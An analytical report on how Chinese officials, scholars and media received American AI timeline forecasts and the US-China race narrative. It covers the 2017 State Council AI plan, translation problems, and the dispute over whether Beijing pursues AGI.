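# How Chinese policy writing has received Western AI timeline forecasts and the idea of an AI race

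## Who writes about AI policy in China, and what would count as influence

Over the past decade, American researchers, companies and government offices have published forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match or exceed human ability. Many of these forecasts also describe a contest with China. Chinese journalists, scholars, army officers and officials read some of this writing, and some of them repeat it. Americans read Chinese texts, mostly in translation, for signs of what the Chinese government intends. It is easy to misjudge whether the American forecasts changed Chinese policy and whether Chinese texts in turn alarmed American policymakers, because Chinese sources differ greatly in weight and translators cover only a small part of what either side writes.

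### Forecasts and the race

A timeline forecast is a published claim about when AI will reach a given level of capability, usually AGI or superintelligence. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across essentially all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across those tasks. A race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach advanced AI first and that the winner gains a decisive advantage.

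The forecast that AGI is near and the idea of an AI race are separate claims. Someone may expect AGI in 2028 without thinking it will favour one country, or may believe in a technology race with China and think AGI is decades away. Authors combine the claims because each strengthens the other. A near date makes a small lead look decisive, and a rival explains why nobody slows down. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has both dated milestones and a plot in which an American company and a Chinese one compete to build superintelligence. A Chinese editor can keep the dates and cut the rivalry, or do the reverse. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also ambiguous, since it can mean merely general-purpose AI.

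### The ranking of Chinese sources

Analysts of Chinese politics have long sorted texts by the issuer's rank. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) takes from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China, the rule that an official comment has as much authority as its issuer has in the institutional hierarchy. Under this rule, writing about AI falls roughly in this order, from highest authority to lowest.

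| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative texts: Politburo readouts, State Council plans | The position that the leadership has chosen to make public | The argument behind it, or what the leaders had read |
| Party-state media: People's Daily, Xinhua, PLA Daily | The official line, where the outlet writes in its own name | That leaders share the view of an individual who signs an article |
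| State-linked scholars and institutes | Which ideas advisers are putting forward | That officials have accepted them |
| Military journals | What officers and army researchers are debating | The army's settled position, unless an institution stands behind the text |
| Commercial tech media | What Chinese readers could see, and what censors tolerated | Any view held by the leadership |
| Forum users | The mood of some members of the public | Official opinion, or public opinion as a whole |

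The Politburo is the party's body of about two dozen senior leaders, and the State Council is China's cabinet. A readout is the official published summary of a closed meeting, not a transcript. Some readouts cover "collective study sessions", in which an outside expert briefs the Politburo on a chosen subject, such as future industries on January 30, 2026. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates such texts, treats the choice of subject as a possible sign of what the leaders consider important. ChinaFile notes that researchers who want to know a leader's personal opinion cannot interview him or read committee minutes, so they have to work from scripted speeches and the party newspaper.

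State media also differ in authority. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"* puts People's Daily, Xinhua and the state broadcaster CCTV at the top and the tabloid Global Times well below them. A People's Daily editorial represents the views of the party's Central Committee, while an article by a named scholar in the same paper does not. Commentaries under the pen name "Zhong Sheng", which sounds like "voice of China", fall somewhere in between, and even specialists have trouble placing them. Michael Swaine's *Chinese Views on Global Governance Since 2008–9* classes them as "quasi-authoritative", but according to The China Project, he elsewhere called them at best a prominent kind of non-authoritative source.

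Foreign newspapers often ignore the ranking. After President-elect Donald Trump spoke by phone with Taiwan's president in late 2016, The Guardian reported in a headline that "state media" had urged China to plan to take the island by force. The source was a Global Times editorial. Miller, whom The China Project quotes via Swaine, considers nothing in Global Times authoritative in any meaningful sense, because the paper is a commercial venture and does not represent its parent, People's Daily.

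Lower-ranked sources can show disagreement. In the texts on global governance that Swaine compared, officials repeated the same six themes before and after 2008, and Zhong Sheng echoed them. Open criticism of the official position came from scholars and journalists, including one at Xiangtan University who wanted a more flexible policy of non-interference.

Matt Sheehan (2024) writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that scholars have more influence on AI policy in China than in the United States. They fill the government's advisory bodies, and Chinese company heads are less willing and less free to lead public debate. Advisers do not necessarily speak for the state, however. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, a counsellor to the State Council, doubted at a Beijing panel in March 2024 that China could pool its existing computing power under central control. The anonymous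 analyst Bit Wise (2024) noted in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* that a government agency, the National Data Administration, was working on a national computing network at the time.

Readers of Chinese military writing can also mistake personal opinion for an institutional view. In *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (War on the Rocks, 2015), the analyst Peter Mattis contrasts two books that Americans like to cite. Thirty-five researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote *The Science of Military Strategy* in coordination with the relevant departments of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Unrestricted Warfare* gives the personal opinions of two colonels. Mattis regards a preference for the colonels' book as a sign that an analyst has little to offer. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* includes a similar caution about any single army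 author.

Commercial editors, at the bottom of the table, print what sells and stop short of what would get them banned. Chinese journalists call this "playing edge ball", after the table-tennis shot that clips the table's edge. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that non-authoritative media therefore reveal the bounds of acceptable debate, and that later deletions show where someone overstepped them. Such outlets reveal almost nothing about what the leaders think.

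### Five steps of evidence

"Influence" can mean anything from a web page that loads in Beijing to a new line in the state budget. It helps to separate five steps, each harder to prove than the one before:

1. The text is accessible to Chinese readers.
2. Somebody in China summarises or translates it.
3. Chinese authors discuss it, whether they agree or not.
4. Its claims or wording appear in authoritative texts.
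5. Chinese policy changes because of it.

Most of the available evidence concerns translation and discussion, which leave public but incomplete traces. In *Valedictory*, her last article for the journal China Leadership Monitor, Alice Miller describes two parallel systems of political publishing. Party-controlled public media announce and explain decisions. "Internal" publications go to authorised readers, carry a wider range of opinion and inform officials before they decide. *Reference News*, a daily of translated foreign reports, was once internal and in the 1970s had a larger circulation than People's Daily. It now has a public website, but other internal channels persist. An American forecast could therefore reach a minister without appearing in the party press, so its absence from the press is weak evidence that nobody important read it.

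Quoting a Western source is weak evidence of influence. In 2025 Zhong Sheng commentaries cited American voices and economic history to argue against the Trump administration's tariffs, and the Lowy Institute reads this partly as an attempt to influence debate inside the United States. A Chinese author may quote an American AI researcher to influence that debate too, without having changed his own mind.

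Most mistakes about influence come from treating similar wording as a sign of borrowing. Suppose an American essay in March contains the sentence "whoever builds superintelligence first will write the rules". A Chinese website translates it in April, and in July a Chinese vice minister tells a conference that no single country should write the rules for AI. The remark looks like a reply, but the essayist and the vice minister may both have been reacting to the same event, such as tighter American controls on chip exports in February. The vice minister may also have been using standard diplomatic language, since Chinese officials were calling for a more equal global order, with a larger role for developing countries, long before the essay appeared. Or the overlap may be chance, because "write the rules" is a stock phrase in both languages. Better evidence of borrowing would be something distinctive,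 such as a coined term, an unusual date, a copied error or an explicit citation.

Judging influence on a phrase requires knowing its history. In October 2023 Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that included a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan found almost the same words in a September 2021 document from an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The wording therefore predates the warnings about losing control of AI that Western scientists made in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The committee's members may have read earlier Western work on AI safety, but any foreign influence on the wording would have to date from 2021 or before, and it would have passed through a Chinese institution.

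Policy changes can also have more than one explanation. A few weeks after Xi's initiative, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI issued at a summit in Britain. Sheehan does not count the signature as proof that the leadership shared those fears. The declaration imposed no new duties, and Chinese officials had reason to sign regardless, because they worried about being excluded from international rule-making. Showing that a forecast changed policy requires some reason to think that Beijing would have acted differently without it.

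### Translation in both directions

American AI writing reaches China quickly. Bit Wise reports that when figures such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, or the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell give interviews, several Chinese outlets immediately translate and analyse them, whereas English-speaking audiences seldom engage with comparable Chinese figures. Commercial tech media such as AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), which are private but operate under state content rules, do much of this work. Their editors choose the essays and are more drawn to those with a famous author or an alarming forecast date. They may publish a full translation, a summary or little more than a headline.

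Miller recommends comparing a Chinese version with its foreign original and noting what the editor left out. Studies of how Chinese outlets handled *AI 2027* and similar essays depend on this method, but it was designed for party newspapers, where an omission reflects political priorities. An editor at a commercial outlet may have cut the passage on China as a precaution or to shorten the article.

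In the other direction, a handful of projects supply most of the Chinese AI texts that English readers see. They include ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast; ChinAI, a newsletter by the scholar Jeffrey Ding; DigiChina at Stanford University; and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025) includes a range of their work, such as DigiChina's full translation of China's 2017 AI plan, ChinAI's version of a paper by researchers at Alibaba and a government institute, and CSET's translation of the 2021 ethics document.

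These projects also select what to translate for readers with particular worries. China had 1,906 newspapers and 10,014 magazines in 2015, according to the official statistics Miller cites. A translator with time for a few articles a week will naturally look for the ones on AGI, safety or war. Anyone who reads only the translations will find Chinese authors preoccupied with those subjects and cannot tell how common that preoccupation is.

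Foreign readers can also mistake a document's status. CSET translated an early draft of a Chinese security standard for generative AI, and Wagner and colleagues warn that the final standard differs from it. They add that two much-discussed drafts of a Chinese AI law are proposals by scholars, not by the government. Translations also vary in quality. Bit Wise published the Beijing panel in a machine-assisted translation, checked by hand only for obvious errors.

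The official English version of a Chinese policy document is often not a safe substitute for the original. Sabine Mokry's *What's Lost in Translation?* compared passages from 91 Chinese foreign policy speeches and documents, issued between 2013 and 2019, with the government's own English versions. Almost half of the documents contained at least one difference in degree or in substance. Of the substantive differences, 91 percent altered the intention a reader would infer, and in 70 percent the Chinese text expressed more ambition at odds with existing international norms. For instance, the Chinese report to the party's 19th Congress describes a government plan to accelerate the transformation of global governance, which the English version renders as encouraging the evolution of that system.

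Corey Lee Bell (2022), who reviewed disputes over Chinese diplomatic statements, found that foreign ministry translations are uneven in quality and that they change the message by accident and perhaps sometimes by design. In the South China Morning Post's *'Never right'* (2025), the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, dismisses Beijing's English versions altogether and tells colleagues to use the originals.

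Reading the Chinese originals does not remove all ambiguity either. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese text on AI *anquan* may concern AI systems escaping human control, hacked servers or forbidden political content. In July 2024 the party leadership adopted a policy document whose official English translation calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation, an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds closer to binding rules. CSIS's *Translation Matters* argues that the translation of one Chinese phrase had a critical effect on the conclusions of a November 2020 State Department paper on the challenge from China.

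Mokry ran the Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL, which picked up all the differences in degree and about 95 and 97 percent of the substantive ones. An American official who doesn't read Chinese can therefore use software to discover that two versions differ, but not to learn what a particular word means in party usage, which is the limitation that Wagner and colleagues stress.

### When a forecast makes itself true

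In 1948, the American sociologist Robert Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the belief true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

A self-fulfilling forecast, likewise, comes true because people believed it and acted on it. For the AI race, this would start with American authors forecasting that advanced AI is near and that China is racing for it. People who shape Chinese policy would come to believe them, and China would act on that belief, for example by funding an AGI programme that it would not otherwise have started. Americans would take the programme as proof, Washington would respond with money, secrecy or export controls, and the two countries would then be racing.

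A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, must start as a false belief. If Beijing was already racing towards AGI for its own reasons, the American authors were simply right, like a depositor who noticed that a bank was already bankrupt. The prediction of a race could also come true even if the predicted date for AGI is wrong. Two governments may talk themselves into a costly contest while AGI arrives decades later than anyone forecast, or never.

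A forecast could also influence Chinese policy without anyone in China believing it. Americans who already expect a race may take a mistranslated speech, a Global Times editorial or two colonels' private opinions as evidence of one, and act on that. China would then be responding to American export controls or military spending, whatever its leaders thought of American essays about superintelligence.

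## The 2016 White House reports, AlphaGo and China's 2017 AI plan

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 is the earliest Chinese AI policy that analysts have traced to American writing. The State Council issued it nine months after the White House published two reports on AI, and some American readers thought it resembled them too closely to be chance. If they were right, American ideas had entered an authoritative text and perhaps changed Chinese policy. After the plan reached Washington in translation, Americans cited its goal for 2030 as evidence that China was racing for dominance in AI.

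### From the Third Offset to the State Council

In late 2014 Chuck Hagel, the American defence secretary, announced the Third Offset Strategy, a programme to keep the American military ahead of its rivals through new technology. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. That October the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey of the field with recommendations for the government, and a companion plan for federal research, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Chinese drafters completed the country's AI plan on July 8, and the State Council released it on July 20.

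The plan, which American readers know mainly from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets goals for three dates. By 2020, China's AI should keep pace with the most advanced countries, and its core AI industry should exceed 150 billion yuan. By 2025, some Chinese technologies should lead the world, and the core industry should exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China should reach world-leading levels in theory, technology and applications, with a core industry of more than a trillion yuan. The plan also admits that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

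Many accounts name AlphaGo, rather than any document, as the trigger for China's AI push. They call it China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into spending more on science. Paul Mozur of The New York Times reported the comparison in July 2017, in an article that AI Business republished as *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*. He attributed it to professors, who told him that AlphaGo had brought new funding into the field. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* adds that there were two professors, unnamed in The Times, who had advised the government.

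Later accounts make bolder claims. According to an August 2017 article on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2017), the matches "galvanized" Chinese politicians and the two professors helped shape the plan. In a text published by the Asia Society, the investor Kai-Fu Lee described a "Sputnik Moment" among the people of Zhongguancun, the Beijing technology district where his fund has its offices. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, which draws on a book by Lee, begins the story with Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the champion's defeat and describes Xi as setting the targets himself.

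Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo about six weeks before the drafters finished a long and detailed plan, so his defeat can hardly have been their reason for starting it. Lee Sedol's defeat, 16 months before the plan, is a more plausible cause. A Chinese official could have watched either match and concluded that AI was advancing quickly without having read any American forecast.

### What Chinese military authors wrote about the United States

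Jinghan Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025) uses counts instead of anecdotes of this kind. Zeng searched CNKI, the largest Chinese academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" (*zhineng*) and "military" (*junshi*) in the title. He found 140, published between 1988 and 2022, mainly by military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. He reviewed all of them, more than 800,000 characters, and used software to count words and the words that appeared near them.

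Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and its name occurs more often than those of all other countries combined. The articles also examine Russia, Japan, Britain and Israel, among others. Hardly anyone published on the subject before 2015, but the number of articles then rose quickly. Zeng links the rise to the Third Offset Strategy, AlphaGo and the White House reports. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the Americans had released the Third Offset Strategy to widen the gap with their opponents and that China urgently needed to catch up.

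The most cited and most downloaded article in the collection is a 2016 analysis of AlphaGo and its military uses by Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University and two co-authors. In another article that year, Hu compared three stages of military modernisation. An army that is late to mechanise can buy newer equipment. One that is late to adopt information technology needs time and scale, but it can close the gap gradually. He thought AI was different, because a war might come first: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up." This is close to the claim in the race narrative that the leader gains a decisive advantage. Hu based it on AlphaGo and on Deep Green, an American military project to help commanders make decisions, and not on a forecast date for AGI. (In 2025 he returned to the subject in an essay that does concern AGI.)

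Zeng finds that Chinese military authors wanted to narrow the gap with the United States and seldom wrote of overtaking it. Two of them ranked China behind Israel and Russia as well as the United States in the practical use of military AI. American headlines at the time often said that China was winning the AI race or had already won it. Zeng concludes that Americans feared losing a lead while Chinese military authors worried about backwardness, and that both fears became arguments for more spending.

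However, his finding does not extend to the State Council. Its 2017 plan set the goal of catching up by 2020, then gaining a "first-mover advantage" and the "commanding heights" of AI technology over the following decade. An officer may want the army to catch up, and a planner may want the country to lead, simply because they have different jobs.

The sample also limits what the counts can show about the plan. People who put "intelligent" and "military" in a title mostly favour military AI, as Zeng acknowledges, and only a few in his sample urged caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, for example, warned in 2022 that hasty adoption could bring the army "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The search would miss an article with "intelligentised warfare" in its title, because the Chinese word for war is not *junshi* ("military"). It would also miss nearly everything by civilian science officials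 and computer scientists, whose views matter more for a plan largely about research and industry. Zeng used only open publications, and he does not treat them as the army's official position.

Frequent mention of the United States is also a weak sign of influence. The United States has the most powerful military and publishes a great deal about it, so Chinese articles on submarines or satellites would probably mention the country often too. Zeng does not compare AI with another military technology, so it is unclear whether AI is unusual. The habit also seems to be old. In the oldest article in his sample, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang described American progress on computer systems for military decisions and urged China to have "some sense of urgency".

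### Did the drafters copy the White House?

*China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania, made the best-known argument that China had copied the American reports. It appeared in Foreign Policy in September 2017. Allen and Kania listed four recommendations that the American reports and the Chinese plan share: more long-term research funding, cooperation between government and technology companies, training for AI specialists, and spending to reduce the risks and social disruption. They also found similarities in the details, and wrote that a reader of both could be forgiven for thinking that the Chinese drafters "had copies of the White House reports on their desks".

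The American research plan has seven strategies, and most of them have a counterpart in the Chinese text.

| Subject | American research plan, October 2016 | State Council plan, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Sustained funding for high-risk work that may pay off in 5 or 10 years, or later | "Long-term support", including for original research "where there is no consensus" |
| People and machines | "Develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration" | "Hybrid and enhanced intelligence", with a human "in the loop" |
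| Data | "Develop shared public datasets and environments for AI training and testing" | "Public data resource libraries, standard test data sets, and cloud service platforms" |
| Ethics and law | Research into ethical, legal and social implications | Ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, the beginnings of a wider system by 2025 |
| Safety | Research to make AI systems reliable and trustworthy | Ability to assess and control AI security by 2025 |
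| Workforce | A study of how many AI specialists the country needs | AI degree courses, more postgraduate places, recruitment of leading scientists from abroad |

The passages on data are the closest match, but any committee of computer scientists in 2016 would have asked for shared data, because machine learning depends on it. Most governments also promise research money and training in their technology plans. None of the passages in the table contains a coined term or a copied error that would point to borrowing. Allen and Kania's line about the desks is a guess based on resemblance, and they do not cite a drafter who had read the reports.

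The two governments also had different aims. The American plan covers only research that private industry was unlikely to fund, and none of its seven strategies has a deadline or a target for the size of the industry. The Chinese plan has both, and it applies to factories, hospitals, courts and cities. Unlike the American plan, it also calls for using AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" for the sake of social stability, and for sharing research platforms between civilian and military users.

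China was also making AI policy before the White House reports came out. The Wilson Center (2017) describes two earlier plans, one for the robotics industry, from April 2016, and a three-year AI plan under the "Internet Plus" programme. The three-year plan dates from May 2016 and was written to carry out a 2015 State Council document, as its opening lines show in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The 2017 plan mentions the three-year plan among China's existing achievements. These dates rule out the October 2016 reports as the origin of Chinese AI policy, but not AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which took place two months before the three-year plan. The 2015 document, though, is older than both. Zeng concedes in a footnote that Chinese AI initiatives began before 2016.

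Several analysts attributed the 2017 plan to China's tradition of central planning. Rogier Creemers, a China specialist at Leiden, wrote *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* with Paul Triolo, Graham Webster and Kania, and titled his section "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning". In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, Lorand Laskai pointed to the same tradition, although he found the plan far more ambitious than the slogan-filled documents that China produces every year. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, presented the plan as a step in the "innovation-driven development strategy", an existing national policy. His explanation does not rule out American influence, since officials would be unlikely to credit Washington in public.

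The plan's opening pages contain the best evidence of foreign influence. The drafters observed that the major developed countries were issuing plans and strategies for AI, and concluded that China had to raise AI "to the national strategic level". They named no country, but the White House had published two such documents the previous autumn. Zeng reports that many Chinese strategists took those documents as a sign that the United States was making AI a national strategy, and writes that China then "swiftly emulated" the approach. The three articles he cites for the strategists' view appeared in 2017 and 2018, so they are poor evidence of what the drafters thought while writing the plan.

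The American reports probably gave Chinese officials a reason to put AI under a single national plan, and perhaps to do so sooner. The evidence that they supplied the plan's contents is much weaker.

### AGI in the White House reports

The drafters of China's 2017 plan could not have taken a short timeline for general AI from the White House reports. In their covering letter to the first report, the science adviser John Holdren and the chief technology officer Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. The committee behind the report agreed with what it saw as the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. The companion plan said that "little progress" had occurred in general AI and that virtually all the advances were in systems for specialised tasks.

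The committee knew of earlier forecast dates. It said expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and cited a survey in which half of the responding AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040. But it distrusted all such forecasts. One review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most placed general AI about 20 years away, whenever they were made. Another found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. The committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

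The American report gives 2030 as the earliest expert date for AGI, while the Chinese plan makes it a deadline for industrial and scientific leadership. The plan mentions general AI only once, in a list of research topics. A Chinese official who accepted the White House view would have expected the 2030 deadline to arrive before human-level AI.

The American reports did not contain much of a race narrative either. The committee advised the government to monitor AI in other countries for early warning of important changes, and thought international dialogue and cooperation could help research. The companion plan noted that the United States no longer published the most papers on deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, and aimed to keep "a world leadership position". The Chinese plan uses stronger language of strategic competition. The Third Offset Strategy, which was explicitly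 about military advantage, is a likelier American source for that language than the reports, and Chinese planners had their own reasons to think in those terms.

### The 2030 goal in Washington

English versions of the plan's 2030 goal differ. In DigiChina's translation, China becomes "the world's primary AI innovation center". In *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà)* (2017), from the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily, it becomes "one of the major" centres. Both are defensible, because the Chinese adjective *zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major" and Chinese has no articles. The newspaper's softer wording resembles what Mokry found in official translations of foreign policy texts. The aim to lead does not depend on this adjective, because the same sentence in the plan also includes the aim of "world-leading levels".

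American authors often made the goal sound stronger. Allen and Kania wrote that China intended to exceed all other nations in AI by 2030. A report posted by WITA (2019), a Washington trade association, listed "dominate global markets for AI" as one of the plan's four goals. A Belfer Center paper described the targets as a path to dominance over AI technology. The plan does contain the phrase "commanding heights", which suggests controlling a position, but "world-leading" could describe a country that shares the lead with others.

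Some of the coverage treated the goal as already achieved or as an act of hostility. Axios ran the headline *China declares AI war with US* (2017). Triolo and Goodrich (2018) complained of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had already overtaken the United States, even though the plan's drafters had listed the areas in which it had not. A New York Times article of February 2018, which CNAS (2018) also carried, described the plan as a "direct challenge to America's lead" and as China's version of the Apollo 11 mission, a comparison Creemers had rejected six months earlier.

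These articles usually aimed to influence American policy. Allen and Kania complained that the Trump administration wanted to cut AI research at the National Science Foundation by 10 percent, to $175 million, and that more than 70 of 100 posts in the White House science office were empty. In claiming that China was carrying out Barack Obama's policies, they were also urging the United States to revive them. Allen warned in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* that without new money and a strategy the United States might lose the race for supremacy. A CNAS commentary from December 2017 was titled *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI. The US Must Match It*.

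A few people did much of this work. Kania helped translate the plan, contributed to the DigiChina analysis, co-wrote the Foreign Policy article and was a source for The New York Times in February 2018. Allen, her co-author, was also a fellow at CNAS. Several articles that reached similar conclusions were therefore not independent readings of the Chinese text.

The political mood also helped. *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* (Hass and Balin) describes how great-power rivalry became the organising principle of American foreign policy under Trump, with almost daily references to the Cold War and frequent talk of an arms race. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to advise on the subject, wrote in its 2021 final report that it took seriously China's ambition to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. The Chinese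 plan gave the commissioners a basis for this, but it contained no commitment to build AGI by 2030.

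## The Chinese term for AGI and the dispute over what Beijing is pursuing

China's Politburo first used *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI, in a public statement on April 28, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The statement was the readout of a regular quarterly meeting on the economy, although some later accounts describe the meeting as a study session on AI. In one sentence, the Politburo called on China to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, create an environment for innovation and guard against risks.

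English versions of this sentence differ. In the South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, the Politburo concludes that China must "pay attention to the development of AGI". Fynn Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (2023), used "general artificial intelligence" and noted that some translators prefer "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Analysts have disagreed ever since about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI, and much of the disagreement depends on how they translate this term. A US congressional commission has claimed that Beijing is racing to develop it.

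### Two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean AI with many uses. *Rengong zhineng* is ordinary Chinese for "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" in the sense of having many uses. Its opposite is *zhuanyong*, "specialised", which describes a program that only recognises faces. A chatbot that translates, writes code and drafts letters is *tongyong* AI in the weaker sense, even if it fails at much of what people can do. Yan Hongxiu distinguishes these two senses in *论通用人工智能之"通"* (2024), an article about the word "general" in the term. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* (2024), Liu Yongmou complains that technical writers have no agreed definition and urges policymakers to examine the competing versions carefully.

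The term began as an equivalent of AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who analyse Chinese science at CSET, told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that Pei Wang proposed it for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as "AGI" in the early 2000s. Usage has since loosened. China Electronics News (2024) reported that the industry had already entered the stage of *tongyong* AI "represented by large models". In a slide deck, CCID (2025), a state research institute for the electronics industry, used the market for large language models to measure the "*tongyong* AI industry". Neither can have meant AI that equals humans at everything, since no such AI was on the market.

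Context often shows which meaning is intended. An author who writes that *tongyong* AI has arrived means general-purpose AI, while one who asks when it will arrive means AGI. *通用人工智能是发展AI的主要方向吗?* ("Is AGI the main direction for the development of AI?"), published in a Chinese computing journal in August 2026, is clearly about AGI because it discusses when the technology might be possible. It then recommends "trustworthy and usable AI" as the main goal. The Politburo's sentence contains no such clue, because a government can attach importance to either kind.

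At least one Chinese brokerage chose the stronger definition, which is close to the American one. Zheshang Securities' *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), a note dated the day of the meeting, defined the term as machines that think like people and do many kinds of work. It recommended seven industries to investors, including smart cars, household appliances and elderly care. The analysts expected little more from the technology than better products.

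### What People's Daily added

A couple of months after the meeting, a People's Daily article on the Politburo's phrase divided AI into two kinds. Specialised AI completes a particular task with a particular set of algorithms. General AI can take in and combine text, images and speech, and apply what it has learned to a new task.

This article has become the main evidence that the Politburo did not mean AGI. In spring 2025, ChinaTalk published a staged debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. The Skeptic argues that party-state media normally clarify major announcements, and that the clarification here described systems that can do several tasks, not systems that outthink humans. Kyle Chan reads the article the same way in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026).

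But the passage, which Chan quotes at length, does not entirely fit his reading. The People's Daily author gives "strong AI" as another name for general AI and compares its reasoning to a person's. "Strong AI" usually refers to something more ambitious than a versatile chatbot. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), a Chinese paper on the dangers such systems might pose, has "AGI" in brackets after "strong AI" in its abstract and uses "Artificial General Intelligence" in its English title. One of its co-authors, Gao Wen, heads Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. ChinaTalk's Believer cites a February 2025 People's Daily article in which Gao wrote that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition".

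The 2023 article therefore supports both readings. Its contrast with specialised AI and its example of a system that handles text, images and speech suggest general-purpose AI, while the synonym and the comparison with human reasoning suggest AGI. The author may not have thought the difference important. ChinaTalk calls the article an op-ed, which would also limit its authority. Heide reports that another state newspaper, Economic Daily, defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which could also describe either.

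### What ministries and cities did with the term

Spending is a better guide to Beijing's aims than definitions of *tongyong* AI. After the Politburo meeting, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included *tongyong* AI in a new funding round, together with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. According to ChinaTalk, the projects were to set up data centres with just 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, by 2025. American companies were building clusters of 100,000. An official who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage would probably have asked for far more.

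The city of Beijing was more ambitious. Its measures of May 2023 offered developers of large models pooled computing power and shared training data, and one of the city's documents described the need for computing power as "urgent". The city also wanted research on "intent alignment", or getting an AI system to do what its users intend. Heide saw all this as a clear shift towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to build. Chan points out that the same measures hardly differ from other Chinese AI policies, which also support computing, data, models and applications, and that they contain no suggestion of a radical change in society.

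Even the title of the measures has no settled English translation. China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) describes them as promoting "general AI". The Beijing Municipal Government's (2023) own English version refers to the "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) sector". CSET's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)*, a translation of a later document, calls them measures on "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence". The policy database AGORA lists them as *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing*. Someone searching for "AGI" will find the policy in only two of these four sources.

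National documents use the term much less. The 2017 plan's only mention is of "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of *tongyong* AI. Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in the August 2025 AI+ plan or in Xi's remarks at the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI.

Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the April session, noted that the readout does not mention AGI, superintelligence, generative AI, large language models or agents. Beijing is clearly interested in large language models, so the omission of AGI does not show a lack of interest in it. Toner inferred only that the leadership did not want to put these newer subjects at the centre of its message, at least for outsiders.

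### The case that Beijing is not racing

ChinaTalk concluded that the Skeptic won the debate. It asked whether policymakers believe AI is likely to surpass humans within years and are investing accordingly. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expect AGI soon, and no central project to build it. The government's caution was also evidence against a race. Baidu showed its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for rules and a licence before releasing it to the public.

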